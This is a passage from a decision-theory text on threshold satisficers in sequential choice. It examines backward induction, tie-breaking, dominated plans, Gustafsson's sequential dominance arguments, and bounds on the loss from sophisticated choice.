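The target must be "at least t", with no upper limit. For example, an agent that wants an expected utility between 50 and 80 accepts the plan of taking G and then 100, which has an expected utility of 55 before the toss. After heads, 100 exceeds its upper limit, so it has to take 60.

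The threshold satisficer by definition applies the same threshold throughout, but the best plan would survive even if the threshold changed, because the branch with the highest expected utility is always either acceptable or at least as good as every alternative. In the coin example, a later threshold above 60 and no higher than 100 would remove the tie, because the 60 would no longer be acceptable.

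### Backward induction under other choice rules

Ties of this kind also arise for agents that use neither thresholds nor expected utilities. *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) studies choice functions, which are rules that pick out the options an agent may take from any menu, given what it knows. The threshold rule and maximising expected utility are both choice functions.

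Huntley and Troffaes compare two ways of solving a decision tree. The agent can list every plan at the start and apply its rule once to the whole list. Alternatively, it can work backwards, delete the plans that its rule rejects at each node, and apply the rule to the remaining plans at the node before. The two methods give the same answer on every tree if and only if the choice function meets four conditions:

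- **Conditioning:** roughly, if two options pay the same in every state that is still possible, the rule treats them alike.
- **Removing rejected options:** deleting options that the rule rejects does not change which others it allows.
- **Adding options:** an option that the rule rejects from one menu stays rejected when the menu grows.
- **Backward mixture:** if the rule rejects an option after heads, it also rejects every plan that combines that option with a fixed payoff on tails.

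Huntley and Troffaes also define a more demanding property, subtree perfectness. A rule has this property if its solution to a whole tree, restricted to some later part, matches its solution to that part alone. In their example, someone can have scones or skip them for a second course of cake or ice cream, and plans to skip them and have ice cream. The solution is subtree perfect if this person would also choose ice cream over cake if scones had never been an option.

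Subtree perfectness holds if and only if the rule meets a slightly stronger conditioning requirement, ranks all options completely and transitively, and has the full mixture property, of which backward mixture is half. Under the full mixture property, the plans the agent may choose before the toss are exactly those that combine an option it may take after heads with the fixed payoff on tails.

The threshold rule ignores payoffs that are no longer possible and ranks options by a single number, so it meets every condition except those about mixtures, which it fails in both directions.

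| Options after heads | Payoff on tails | Allowed after heads | Allowed before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or 60 | 10 | both | only the plan with 100 (55 against 35) |
| 60 or 40 | 70 | only 60 | both plans (65 and 55) |

When tails pays 70, the threshold rule violates backward mixture. The later self rejects a sure 40, so backward induction deletes the plan of taking 40 after heads, even though that plan is worth 55 and would have been acceptable at the start. The two methods of solving a tree can therefore disagree for a satisficer. The disagreement does no harm here because the plan worth 65 is still available.

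When tails pays 10, the rule satisfies backward mixture but violates the full mixture property. The later self may take the 60, even though the plan to take it was unacceptable before the toss. The satisficer's loss comes from this violation, which the conditions for backward induction do not rule out.

Huntley and Troffaes give an example of a rule that meets all four conditions for backward induction but lacks subtree perfectness. Under pointwise dominance, an agent rejects an option only if another pays at least as much in every state and more in some state. Suppose the agent can take a sure 50 now, or continue and choose between two bets before a coin is tossed. The first bet pays 40 on heads and 50 on tails, and the second pays 90 on heads and nothing on tails. At the start, the agent rejects the plan to continue and take the first bet, because the sure 50 dominates it. Once it has continued,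 it may take either bet, because neither dominates the other. The agent can therefore continue with the plan of taking the second bet, which the rule allows, and then take the first bet, which it rejected at the start.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, look for ways to shorten calculations in large trees when the agent has a set of possible probabilities. One of their results bears directly on whether the best plan survives. They state without proof that an agent can prune a tree with a permissive rule, apply a stricter rule to the surviving plans, and find exactly the plans that the stricter rule would have selected from the full list. This requires that the stricter rule meet the four conditions and never select an option that the permissive rule rejects.

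Expected utility maximisation can serve as the stricter rule and the threshold rule as the permissive one. Maximisation meets the four conditions when every event in the tree has positive probability. Under either supplementary rule, a threshold satisficer may choose anything a maximiser would choose. So pruning a tree with the threshold rule never removes a plan with the highest expected utility, which agrees with the proof above.

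Other rules that fail backward mixture can do worse. Siniscalchi's urn agent, for example, judges options by their worst case. Huntley and Troffaes point out that backward induction with this rule can delete all the best plans and leave only an inferior one. This happened in the earlier version of the urn problem, where backward induction deleted the plan to guess blue and the agent settled for the safe option.

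In the coin example, Huntley and Troffaes's backward induction selects G followed by 100. It keeps both payoffs after heads, then applies the threshold rule at the coin toss. There it deletes the plan to take 60, whose expected value of 35 is below the threshold, and keeps the plan to take 100, whose expected value of 55 meets it. The agent's first choice is then between D and G followed by 100, and only G followed by 100 is acceptable.

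The procedure therefore assumes that the later self breaks ties favourably. It deletes the 60 because of a comparison made before the toss, but the later self chooses after the toss, when it finds the 60 acceptable. Huntley and Troffaes note that only the agent's own resolution holds it to such a plan, because it can change its policy at any decision node. One might therefore accept such a solution only for agents that cannot change their minds, for example because they have instructed others in advance to carry out the plan.

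### Secondary aims

A satisficer may have a rule for choosing among acceptable options, such as taking the one that requires the least effort. If so, the options may no longer tie.

Effort can enter the agent's decision as part of utility or as a secondary aim. Gustafsson's definition of an outcome implies that anything the agent cares about is part of utility. Treating effort this way changes very little. If the extra effort of collecting the 100 lowers utility by 1, the later self chooses between 99 and 60, and both are still acceptable. If saving effort is a secondary aim, it stays out of the expected utility calculation, and the agent uses it only to select among the options that reach the threshold of 50. The later self then strictly prefers the 60 if collecting it takes slightly less effort. The extra 40 units of utility do not count, because both payoffs reach the threshold.

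The same secondary aim has no effect at the start, because G followed by 100 is then the only acceptable plan. The earlier self wants the 100 and the later self wants the 60, a real conflict like the one Hammond's addict faces. The best plan fails at step 1 of the proof, because the later self may no longer take that plan's branch. Weak Commitment does not help, since it covers only cases of indifference. Here q is 0, and a maximise-when-short agent takes D.

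An agent may not know in advance which payoff will be easier to collect. If r is the probability that the 60 will be easier, q is 1 − r. G is acceptable only if r is at most 25 per cent, and a maximise-when-short agent prefers G to D only if r is below 42.5 per cent. The value of G depends only on how likely the 60 is to be easier, so a small difference in effort matters as much as a large one.

The earlier self cannot solve this problem by making the 100 more attractive. Huntley and Troffaes observe that when a rule allows several options, adding a small incentive to one of them need not make it the only choice. For a threshold satisficer, even a large incentive doesn't work. If the 100 becomes 1,000, the 60 is still acceptable, and a later self that wants to save effort still takes it. A penalty on the 60 works if it exceeds 10, because the 60 then falls below the threshold. The agent never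 incurs the penalty, and G is worth 55. But like Strotz's methods of precommitment, this solution requires an option that the original problem does not contain.

Some secondary aims help the agent. If it always takes the acceptable option with the highest expected utility, q is 1 and the loss disappears. But a maximise-when-short agent with this aim avoids the loss only by choosing exactly as a maximiser would.

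A less drastic aim is to continue with the present plan whenever that is acceptable. The agent can still settle for plans that are good enough, and it never has to take an option that its threshold excludes. But this aim conflicts with separability, because it makes the later self's choice depend on a past plan. The set of acceptable options remains separable, and the past affects only which of them the later self chooses.

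### Unknown tie-breaking

So far the agent has been able to assign a probability, q, to taking the 100. An agent that knows its later self breaks ties at random can set q at ½, but one that knows nothing about how its later self breaks ties can only place q somewhere from 0 to 1.

Huntley and Troffaes describe a proposal for such cases that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made in 1988. The agent solves the tree backwards. When its rule allows several options at a choice node, the agent treats the node as a chance node and assumes complete ignorance about which option will result. It assigns no probability to the later choice, just as it would assign none to drawing a particular ball from an urn with unknown contents.

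In the coin example, this gives G a range of possible values from 35 to 55, depending on q. The threshold rule needs a single expected utility to compare with 50, so it does not apply to a range. Huntley and Troffaes make the same point in general terms: Seidenfeld's proposal works only for choice functions that can represent complete ignorance. A threshold satisficer that adopts it needs an additional rule, and different rules lead to different choices:

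- **Worst case:** the agent values G at 35. Neither G nor D is acceptable, and a maximise-when-short agent takes D.
- **Best case:** the agent values G at 55 and takes it.
- **Best for some probability:** the agent may take any option that has the highest expected utility for at least one value of q. It may therefore take either G or D, because G is better when q is above 0.575 and D is better when q is below it. Huntley and Troffaes call this rule E-admissibility and attribute it to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

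Seidenfeld's treatment of ties is one side of a dispute over whether an agent may substitute one tied option for another at a choice node. Seidenfeld continued the dispute in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000), a reply to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz.

The agent does not always need to know how it will break ties. If the payoffs after heads were 100 and 95, G would be worth between 52.5 and 55, and the agent could accept it without predicting which option it would later choose. The same holds whenever the lower of the two payoffs is at least 90.

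## When the chosen plan is dominated

A sophisticated satisficer that takes D gets 84 if the coin lands heads and 9 if it lands tails. Choosing G and then taking the 100 would have given it 100 if heads and 10 if tails, which is more in both cases. Many decision theorists regard such a choice as irrational. But one plan can be worse than another in several senses, and a satisficer by definition accepts plans that are worse in some of them.

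### Three senses of "worse"

One plan statewise dominates another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. The dominance is strict if the plan is better in every state. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, calls the rule against choosing strictly dominated options undisputed. The rule against options that are worse in some states and equal in the rest is less secure, because the states where they are worse may be negligible.

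A plan can also be worse because it has lower expected utility, or because the agent ranks it lower. These two senses are the same for a maximiser, but a threshold satisficer treats all plans that reach 50 as ties, even when their expected utilities differ. The table compares four options with G followed by 100, which is worth 55.

| Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Does G followed by 100 statewise dominate it? | Does the agent rank it lower? |
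|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (option D) | 9 | 46.5 | yes | yes |
| 99 | 9 | 54 | yes | no |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | no | yes |
| 82 | 20 | 51 | no | no |

All four have lower expected utility. A dominated option must have lower expected utility if the states in which it is worse have positive probability, and so must any option the agent ranks lower. But an option can be dominated without being ranked lower, or vice versa. D is dominated, ranked lower by the agent, and lower in expected utility.

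Statewise dominance depends on which payoff goes with which side of the coin. If D paid 9 on heads and 84 on tails, G followed by 100 would no longer statewise dominate it, because on tails D would pay 84 and G followed by 100 would pay only 10. Stochastic dominance depends only on the chance of each payoff, which would be the same as before. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying a given amount or less is never higher, and is lower for at least one amount. G followed by 100 stochastically dominates D either way. Etchart-Vincent treats the risk of choosing a stochastically dominated plan as a serious objection to sophisticated choice by agents that violate the independence axiom.

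Dominance counts against a choice only if the payoffs include everything the agent cares about. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe a benefactor who can give a good to one person outright, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets it, in which case the winner bears a small loss. If only the good itself counts, the outright gift is better however the coin lands. They argue that the benefactor may still rationally prefer the toss, because giving people equal chances can have value in itself. The satisficer cannot defend D this way, since its utilities already include everything it cares about.

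### The cost of the threshold and the cost of sophistication

Suppose D pays 99 on heads instead of 84, and still pays 9 on tails, which raises its expected value to 54. A sophisticated agent that expects to take the 60 after choosing G values G at 35, so only D is acceptable. The agent chooses D, even though choosing G and then taking the 100 strictly dominates D.

A resolute satisficer may also choose a dominated plan, because it compares plans worth 55, 54 and 35 and finds the first two acceptable. It can do this without predicting what its later self will do. It could even do so in a single choice, by taking a sure 60 when a sure 100 was available. This drawback comes from having a threshold, so objecting to it means objecting to satisficing in general.

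With the original D, a resolute satisficer has to choose G and then take the 100, because no other plan reaches 50. Only the sophisticated agent takes D. Sophistication is therefore a disadvantage when the agent ends with a plan that a resolute agent with the same threshold would have rejected. Whether another plan dominates the chosen one does not determine whether this has happened.

An agent that makes no prediction about its later self may even have to take the dominated option. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes a rule for agents whose later choices could go more than one way, called precautionary backward induction. Under *Money-Pump Arguments*'s rule, it is irrational to choose X over Y if two conditions hold:

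- X could lead, through rational later choices, to a result that the agent ranks below some result of Y.
- Y could not lead to a result that the agent ranks below some result of X.

When D pays 99 or 9, choosing G could lead to a plan worth 35, which the agent ranks below D. The best plan G could lead to is worth 55, which the agent ranks equal to D's 54. The rule therefore requires the agent to take D. With the original D, the rule gives a maximise-when-short agent no guidance, because D's 46.5 lies between G's possible values of 55 and 35. An indifferent-when-short agent has to take G, since it ranks 35 no worse than 46.5.

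### When the agent can lose by its own ranking

The first loss matters under both supplementary rules. It occurs when some plan reaches t at the start but the plan the agent carries out does not. The conditions for this loss follow from the definitions.

Take an option that leads to a single chance node, where each branch ends in a payoff or in one last choice. Let p_i be the probability of branch i and M_i the highest expected utility the agent could get there. The best plan that starts with this option is worth the sum of p_i × M_i. For a maximise-when-short agent, a loss requires four things:

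1. **A shortfall.** On some branch, M_i is below t. If the agent could reach t on every branch, each later self would take something worth at least t, and so the average would be at least t.
2. **A surplus that makes up for it.** On another branch, M_i is above t by enough to bring the average up to t. Otherwise the option could not have reached t under any plan.
3. **A later self that may give up the surplus.** On a branch with a surplus, the later self has another acceptable option that is worth less. If it always took the best one, the agent would get the full average.
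4. **No other way to reach t.** The agent does not expect any other first option to reach t, or it would take that option instead.

In the coin example, the outcome on tails is 40 below the threshold, and the best outcome on heads is 50 above it. Each has a probability of ½, so the best plan's expected value is 25 − 20 = 5 above the threshold. Taking the 60 on heads gives 40 less than the best outcome, which lowers the plan's expected value by 20 and puts it below the threshold.

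In general, let V_i be the expected utility of what the later self takes on branch i. The option falls below t if

the sum of p_i × (M_i − V_i) is greater than the sum of p_i × M_i, minus t.

The left side is what the later selves give up, weighted by probability, and the right side is the best plan's margin.

The coin's bias therefore matters as well as the payoffs. G followed by 100 reaches 50 if the probability of heads is at least 44.4 per cent, and D reaches it at about 54.7 per cent. Between these figures, an agent that expects to take the 60 misses the threshold when it could have met it. From 54.7 per cent up, D is acceptable, so the agent may still choose a dominated option, but a resolute satisficer would accept it too. At 80 per cent, even G followed by 60 reaches 50.

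A maximise-when-short agent can also lose when no plan reaches t. Suppose the probability of heads is 40 per cent, so that G followed by 100 is worth 46, D is worth 39 and G followed by 60 is worth 30. An agent that expects to take the 60 after choosing G will choose D, even though it prefers G followed by 100. An indifferent-when-short agent ranks all three plans equally, so it loses nothing by its own ranking.

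The indifferent-when-short agent has a different weakness, because its later choices can increase a shortfall. Suppose a fair coin gives 95 on heads and a choice between 10 and 0 on tails. The plan to take the 10 has an expected value of 52.5. But after tails neither payoff is acceptable, so this agent may take the 0, which reduces the expected value to 47.5. A maximise-when-short agent would take the 10.

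### Positions from which the agent always reaches the threshold

By the shortfall condition, the agent can avoid the loss if some first option leads only to branches where it can reach t. Sophisticated choice then reaches t no matter how the later selves break ties.

This needs a more careful statement in longer trees. Suppose an option leads to a fair coin toss, where heads pays 50 and tails starts the original coin example. The agent could get at least 50 on both branches, since the best plan in the coin example is worth 55. But a maximise-when-short agent that expects to take the 60 later will choose D there and get 46.5, so the option is worth 48.25. The option looked safe because a plan worth 55 existed, but that plan depended on a later surplus.

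To rule out such cases, call a position safe if it meets one of these conditions:

- No choices remain, and the expected utility is at least t.
- It is a choice node, and at least one of its branches is safe.
- It is a chance node, and all of its branches are safe.

A sophisticated satisficer has an expected utility of at least t from every safe position. The proof is by backward induction to the first choice. At a safe position where no choices remain, expected utility is at least t by definition. At a safe choice node, at least one branch is safe, so the agent expects that branch to be worth at least t. The threshold rule then requires the agent to take a branch that it expects to be worth at least t, though it need not be the safe one. At a safe chance node, every branch is worth at least t, so their average is too.

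If tails paid 50 instead of 10, for example, G would be safe, worth 75 if the later self took the 100 and 55 if it took the 60. The agent could still end up with a dominated plan, because taking the 60 would leave it worse off on heads and no better off on tails. But that plan would be acceptable, and a resolute satisficer might choose it too.

An option can reach the threshold without being safe. If tails paid 40, G followed by 60 would have an expected value of exactly 50, even though the agent could not reach 50 after tails.

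### A later self that prefers to deviate

Sophisticated agents can also choose dominated plans when their later selves are not indifferent. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with an agent that dislikes unknown probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent will draw a ball after tossing a fair coin, and it has two options at the start:

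- **Bet early.** The agent gets 1 for certain, plus 100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow.
- **Wait.** Once the agent knows how the coin landed, it can bet on red for 100. Alternatively, it can take 2 for certain plus a bet for 100 on black after heads, or on yellow after tails.

Jaffray uses an arbitrarily small amount and twice that amount where this version has 1 and 2.

After the toss, the bet on red is worth 33.3, because its chance of winning is exactly one third. The individual chances of drawing black and yellow are unknown, so the agent gives each colour less weight. If that weight is ¼, the alternative is worth 2 + 25 = 27. Whichever way the coin lands, the later self strictly prefers to bet on red.

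Before the toss, the agent ranks its plans differently. Betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability exactly one third, because those two colours make up two thirds of the balls and the coin is fair. This plan is worth 35.3, compared with 34.3 for the early bet and 33.3 for waiting to bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would bet on red if it waited, so it bets early. It gets 1 less than the best plan would have paid, however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn.

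As in the coin example, Jaffray's agent settles for its second-best plan. But no tie-breaking rule can help here, because the agent's later self is not indifferent, as the satisficer's is. To follow the best plan, it would have to act against its later preference and take a bet it values at 27 over one it values at 33.3.

### Justifiable choice

Jaffray looks for ways for successive selves to cooperate so that they could avoid dominated plans. The selves belong to one person, so they have some interests in common and cannot hide their intentions from each other. In the least demanding form of cooperation, called justifiable choice, each self makes only choices that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent first removes all other choices from the tree and then uses backward induction on what is left.

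Jaffray shows that this protects the agent from paying to return to an earlier position and from paying to avoid information. In the urn example, it removes the early bet but leaves the bet on red, because no other plan pays as much when the ball is red. The agent therefore waits and bets on red, which avoids a dominated plan, although at the start it preferred the early bet.

Justifiable choice works better in the coin example. G followed by 100 dominates both other plans. It yields more than D however the coin lands, and compared with G followed by 60, it yields more on heads and the same on tails. The agent therefore removes D and the 60, so it must choose G and then take the 100.

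This result depends on the 100 being certain. Suppose it is replaced by an even chance of 200 or 0, decided by a second coin toss. The expected utilities are still 55, 46.5 and 35, but none of the three plans dominates another. D and the 60 both beat the gamble when it pays 0, and D and G followed by 60 each do better than the other on one outcome of the first toss. Justifiable choice therefore removes none of the plans. An agent that expects to take the 60 still values G at 35, so a maximise-when-short agent takes D. D is no longer dominated, even stochastically, but it is still unacceptable, and the agent could have had a plan worth 55.

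Jaffray also shows that justifiable choice can leave an agent with a dominated plan, because each choice may belong to a different undominated plan. For example, a satisficer might be able to take a sure 61 or toss a coin. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent then chooses between a sure 60 and an even chance of 200 or 0. Taking the 60 after heads is justifiable because it belongs to the undominated plan of taking the 60 after heads and the gamble after tails. Taking the 60 after tails is justifiable by the same reasoning, with heads and tails swapped. But an agent that takes the 60 after either result ends with a sure 60 when it could have had a sure 61.

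A more demanding procedure in Jaffray's *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* keeps track of whole plans. The agent lists undominated plans and works backwards through the tree. The self at each node can veto a plan if it is worse for that self than the best listed plan still available by more than a fixed amount. At the start, the agent chooses the best surviving plan. Jaffray warns that the procedure can fail if the selves tolerate too little loss, since they may veto every plan.

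In the urn example, the later selves would have to accept a loss of 6.3. A threshold satisficer that measures losses by its own ranking can set the limit at zero. After heads, the 100 and the 60 tie, so the later self has no reason to veto either. The same is true when the gamble on 200 replaces the 100, because the gamble's expected utility also reaches 50. In both versions, the plan worth 55 remains available and the first self chooses it. The later self must then follow that plan, as it would if it broke ties in the first self's favour.

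### Gustafsson's sequential dominance argument

The satisficer's problem comes from violating the independence axiom. A sequential dominance argument for the axiom is meant to show that anyone who violates it would have to act against their own preferences in some sequence of choices. Gustafsson gives several such arguments for stronger and weaker versions of the axiom.

The simplest is directed at agents whose preferences reverse. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and C to the matching mixture of A and C. Chance either gives it C or lets it choose between A and B. Before chance decides, the agent prefers the plan to take B. If it gets to choose, it prefers A. The argument needs two premises:

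- **Prospect Guidance:** if the agent prefers what one available plan offers to what another offers, it will not follow the second. This applies at every point the agent could reach.
- **Preferential Invulnerability:** if having certain preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

Whatever the agent plans to do, it violates Prospect Guidance at one point or the other. By Preferential Invulnerability, its preferences are irrational.

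A threshold satisficer never reverses a preference, so this argument does not apply to it. Gustafsson shows that ruling out reversals is not enough to establish expected utility theory by inventing a rule called Cancelling Utility Theory. Under this rule, a lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a "cancelling" outcome, or zero if the difference is negative. This produces ties at the bottom of the ranking, whereas the maximise-when-short ranking has ties at the top. Both rankings satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity and involve no preference reversals, but neither is a version of expected utility theory.

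To reach the satisficer's kind of violation, Gustafsson needs four more premises: Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity of Strict Preference and the Strong Principle of Equiprobable Dominance. The strategy is to start from a tie that becomes a strict preference and derive a reversal from it. With the numbers from the coin example, the steps are as follows:

1. The agent prefers the even chance of 100 or 10 to the even chance of 60 or 10. By Continuity of Strict Preference, it still prefers the first lottery if both its outcomes become slightly worse, say 98 and 9.
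2. By the dominance principle, it prefers 100 to 98. Since 60 ties with 100, Transitivity implies that it also prefers 60 to 98.
3. By the dominance principle, it prefers an even chance of 98 or 10 to an even chance of 98 or 9. By Transitivity, it then prefers the even chance of 98 or 10 to the even chance of 60 or 10.
4. The agent therefore prefers 60 to 98, but prefers the mixture containing 98 to the one containing 60. This is a reversal, which the simpler argument rules out.

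The conclusion of step 2 does not hold for a threshold satisficer, which regards 60, 98 and 100 as equally acceptable. The derivation fails because the satisficer violates two of its premises.

| Premise | Does the threshold satisficer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Continuity of Strict Preference | No |
| Strong Principle of Equiprobable Dominance | No |
| Prospect Guidance | It can, if it breaks ties favourably |
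| Preferential Invulnerability | Its preferences never force it to violate Prospect Guidance |

Continuity of Strict Preference requires that each outcome can become less preferred without changing which lottery the agent prefers. The satisficer does not prefer 100 to 98, and a less preferred replacement for 100 would have to be below 50. If the 10 is also reduced, the mixture is worth less than 30, and the agent no longer prefers it to the mixture worth 35. An indifferent-when-short agent also fails the premise because, for that agent, no outcome is less preferred than 10.

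The Strong Principle of Equiprobable Dominance applies when the outcomes of two lotteries can be paired so that both outcomes in each pair have the same probability. If the agent finds every outcome of the first lottery at least as good as its partner, and prefers at least one, it must prefer the first lottery. A maximise-when-short agent violates this principle when it compares D, which pays 84 or 9, with G followed by 60, which pays 60 or 10. It ranks 84 and 60 equally and prefers 10 to 9, so it should prefer G followed by 60, but it prefers D, whose expected value is 11.5 higher. An indifferent-when-short agent also violates the principle. It prefers 80 to 40, but it ranks a half-and-half mixture of 80 and 0, worth 40, equally with a half-and-half mixture of 40 and 0, worth 20.

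*Money-Pump Arguments* restates the argument in terms of "sourings". A souring of an option is the same as that option except that it is certain to be worse in some respect the agent cares about. This avoids the difficulty about what counts as less preferred, since a sure 98 can be a souring of a sure 100 even if the agent is indifferent between them. But for violations like the satisficer's, the book adds the Souring Principle, which requires the agent to prefer every option to its sourings. A satisficer violates this principle whenever an option and its souring both reach t.

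Gustafsson defends the dominance premises against people with Allais preferences by pointing out that none of their preferences between two lotteries violates those premises. The premises therefore do not assume what is in dispute. This defence does not work against the satisficer, whose individual rankings do violate the strong dominance principle and the Souring Principle. Someone who already thinks it irrational to settle for 98 when 100 is available will accept the argument, but a defender of satisficing has no reason to grant its premises.

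*Money-Pump Arguments* addresses some agents that ignore small losses. In its example, a person is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston, whether the Boston trip is free or costs $1, but prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. It argues that a series of offers could make such a person pay for something they could have kept for free. This argument relies on the preference for the free Boston trip, which a satisficer lacks if both versions of that trip reach t. The satisficer may give the dollar away, but its preferences do not compel it to.

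The coin example makes the same point. It has the structure of the Independence Money Pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* uses against agents whose preferences reverse. A maximise-when-short agent would have to take D if its later self strictly preferred the 60. But its later self is indifferent between the 60 and the 100, so its preferences also allow the best plan. The proof about favourable ties shows that they do so in every finite tree with known, positive probabilities. An agent disposed to take the 60 after G violates Prospect Guidance before the toss if it could have planned to take the 100, but the violation comes from how it breaks ties, since its preferences also allow it to take the 100.

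One could instead say that the satisficer prefers 100 to 60, because 100 has more utility, and that the threshold only determines what it is willing to choose. Its preferences then conform to expected utility theory and satisfy the independence axiom, so Gustafsson's arguments don't count against them. But the agent violates Prospect Guidance whenever it takes 60 when 100 is available, even if that is the only choice it ever makes.

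## How large the loss is compared with resolute choice

To measure how much a satisficer loses through sophisticated choice, we need to know what a resolute satisficer would have got. The threshold only partly determines this, because a resolute satisficer may choose any plan that reaches it.

### Two measures of the loss

If some plan reaches t, a resolute satisficer's expected utility can be anything from t up to the value of the best plan. This suggests two measures of how badly a sophisticated agent does:

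- **Shortfall:** how far its expected utility is below t, or zero if it reaches t.
- **Gap:** how far its expected utility is below that of the best plan.

A sophisticated agent that misses t loses at least the shortfall and at most the gap compared with a resolute one.

In the coin example with adverse tie-breaking, a maximise-when-short agent takes D, worth 46.5. Its shortfall is 3.5 and its gap is 8.5. The resolute agent has only one acceptable plan, worth 55, so here the loss equals the gap. Without D, the sophisticated agent would have to take G and would expect 35, so the shortfall would be 15 and the gap 20.

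When an available plan reaches the threshold t, only the shortfall below t matters by the agent's own ranking, because a resolute satisficer may also settle for less than the best plan.

Both measures are differences because ratios of utilities depend on where the scale's zero is set. In the coin example, the sophisticated agent gets about 85 per cent of the best plan's value. Adding 1,000 to every payoff and to the threshold would not change its choices, but would raise that figure to over 99 per cent. The shortfall would still be 3.5 and the gap 8.5.

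### A floor under the maximise-when-short rule

Under the maximise-when-short rule, a sophisticated agent that predicts its later choices correctly has an expected utility at least as high as the highest value of E[min(U, t)] that any plan offers, however its later selves break ties. In the coin example, this lower bound is 30, because when payoffs above 50 are counted as 50, G has an expected value of 30 and D has 29.5.

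The proof uses backward induction and follows from the definitions. Let V(n) be the expected utility of what the agent will actually do from position n onwards. Let C(n) be the highest expected capped utility of any plan available from n, which is at most t. The proof shows that V(n) is at least C(n) at every position.

1. At a final payoff, V(n) is the payoff itself, and C(n) is the same payoff capped at t. Capping never raises a number.
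2. At a chance node, V(n) and C(n) are averages over the same branches with the same probabilities. If V is at least C on every branch, its average is at least as high too.
3. At a choice node, some branch m has the highest capped value, so C(m) = C(n) and V(m) is at least C(n). If any branch is worth t or more, the agent takes one that is, and C(n) is no more than t. If no branch is worth t, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility, which is at least V(m).

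It follows that the gap can be no larger than the best plan's expected excess over t, since capping the plan's payoffs lowers its value by that amount. A plan's expected undershoot is the average amount by which its payoffs fall short of t. Its capped value is below t by this amount, so the shortfall can be no larger than the expected undershoot of any plan in the tree.

In the coin example, the best plan pays 50 more than the threshold on heads, so its expected excess is 25. The gap is 8.5 with D and 20 without it. Option G pays 40 less than the threshold on tails, so its expected undershoot is 20. The shortfall is 3.5 with D and 15 without it.

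The floor is low here because it caps D's payoff of 84 at 50, although no later choice could make D worse. The proof also works if, once the agent has no choices left, we cap a lottery's expected utility instead of each payoff separately. D then counts as 46.5 and G still counts as 30. The improved floor is 46.5, which is what the agent gets.

### A case that meets both bounds

No better general bounds of this form are possible, because some problems reach them exactly. Suppose that with probability p the later self can choose between t/p and t, and otherwise the agent gets 0. An agent that commits to the larger payoff has an expected utility of p × t/p = t. If the later self instead takes t, which is also acceptable, the expected utility is only pt.

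With t = 50 and p = 0.1, the later self has a 0.1 chance of choosing between 500 and 50. Committing to 500 has an expected value of 50. Under sophisticated choice, the later self takes 50, so the expected value is only 5. Sophisticated choice therefore falls 45 short of both commitment and the threshold. The best plan's expected excess over the threshold (0.1 × 450) and its expected undershoot (0.9 × 50) are also 45 each.

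The gap has no upper limit across problems. If option G in the coin example paid 1,000 instead of 100, the best plan would be worth 505. An agent that expected to take the 60 would still choose D, leaving a gap of 458.5. The shortfall would still be 3.5, because the plan's undershoot comes from tails and does not depend on G's payoff.

| Problem | Best plan | Sophisticated agent, adverse ties | Shortfall | Gap | Simple floor |
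|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin example | 55 | 46.5 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 30 |
| Coin example without D | 55 | 35 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Coin example with 1,000 for 100 | 505 | 46.5 | 3.5 | 458.5 | 30 |
| One chance in ten of choosing 500 or 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

### Agents without a floor

Step 3 of the proof fails under the indifferent-when-short rule, because an agent with no acceptable branch may then take the worst one. Suppose a fair coin yields 95 on heads and a choice between 10 and −1,000 on tails. The plan to take the 10 is worth 52.5, and its capped value is 30. But after tails neither payoff reaches 50, so the later self may take the −1,000. In that case, the agent's expected utility before the toss is −452.5, and a lower worst payoff would reduce it further.

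A naive agent also lacks the floor, even under the maximise-when-short rule. Suppose it can take a sure 49 or the gamble, which has a one in ten chance of leading to a choice between 500 and 50. It gambles because it plans to take the 500, which makes the plan worth 50. If its later self takes the 50, it has given up a sure 49 for a gamble worth 5. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and take the 49.

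### When applying the threshold again helps

Sophisticated choice can also give a satisficer a higher expected value than resolute choice does. Suppose a fair coin toss pays 70 on heads and a choice of 60 or 40 on tails. Planning to take the 60 has an expected value of 65, and planning to take the 40 has an expected value of 55. Both plans are acceptable at the start, so a resolute satisficer may adopt the second and carry it out. A sophisticated satisficer has to reject the 40 after tails, so its expected value is always 65.

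A resolute satisficer can use the surplus on heads to offset a low payoff on tails, but an agent that applies its threshold again after the coin lands tails cannot. The sophisticated satisficer's resulting advantage grows without limit as the stakes increase. If heads pays 1,000 and tails offers a choice of 60 or −900, the two plans have expected values of 530 and 50. A resolute satisficer may settle for the plan worth 50, while a sophisticated one gets the plan worth 530.

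This advantage differs in kind from the loss in the coin example. The resolute satisficer still reaches its threshold, so it loses nothing by its own ranking, whereas a sophisticated agent that ends with D misses a threshold it could have reached.

An agent that revises its goal behaves more like the resolute one here. After tails, a scheme like Dima and colleagues' could lower the goal from "at least 50" to "at least 30", because 70 on heads and 30 on tails average 50. The agent could then accept the 40. Dima and colleagues note that, under their algorithm, an agent that starts as a satisficer can avoid maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

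### The price of commitment

We can also measure the loss by how much the agent would pay to prevent it. Suppose that before the toss the agent can pay a fee c for a version of G without the 60, and that the fee is deducted from both remaining payoffs. This version is worth 55 − c.

A maximise-when-short agent that expects to take the 60 would rather pay any fee below 8.5 than settle for D. If the fee is between 5 and 8.5, the plan it buys is no longer acceptable, but the plan falls short of the threshold by less than D does.

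An indifferent-when-short agent has to pay any fee up to 5, because the version without the 60 is then its only acceptable option. If the fee is above 5, none of its options reaches 50, so it may pay or refuse.
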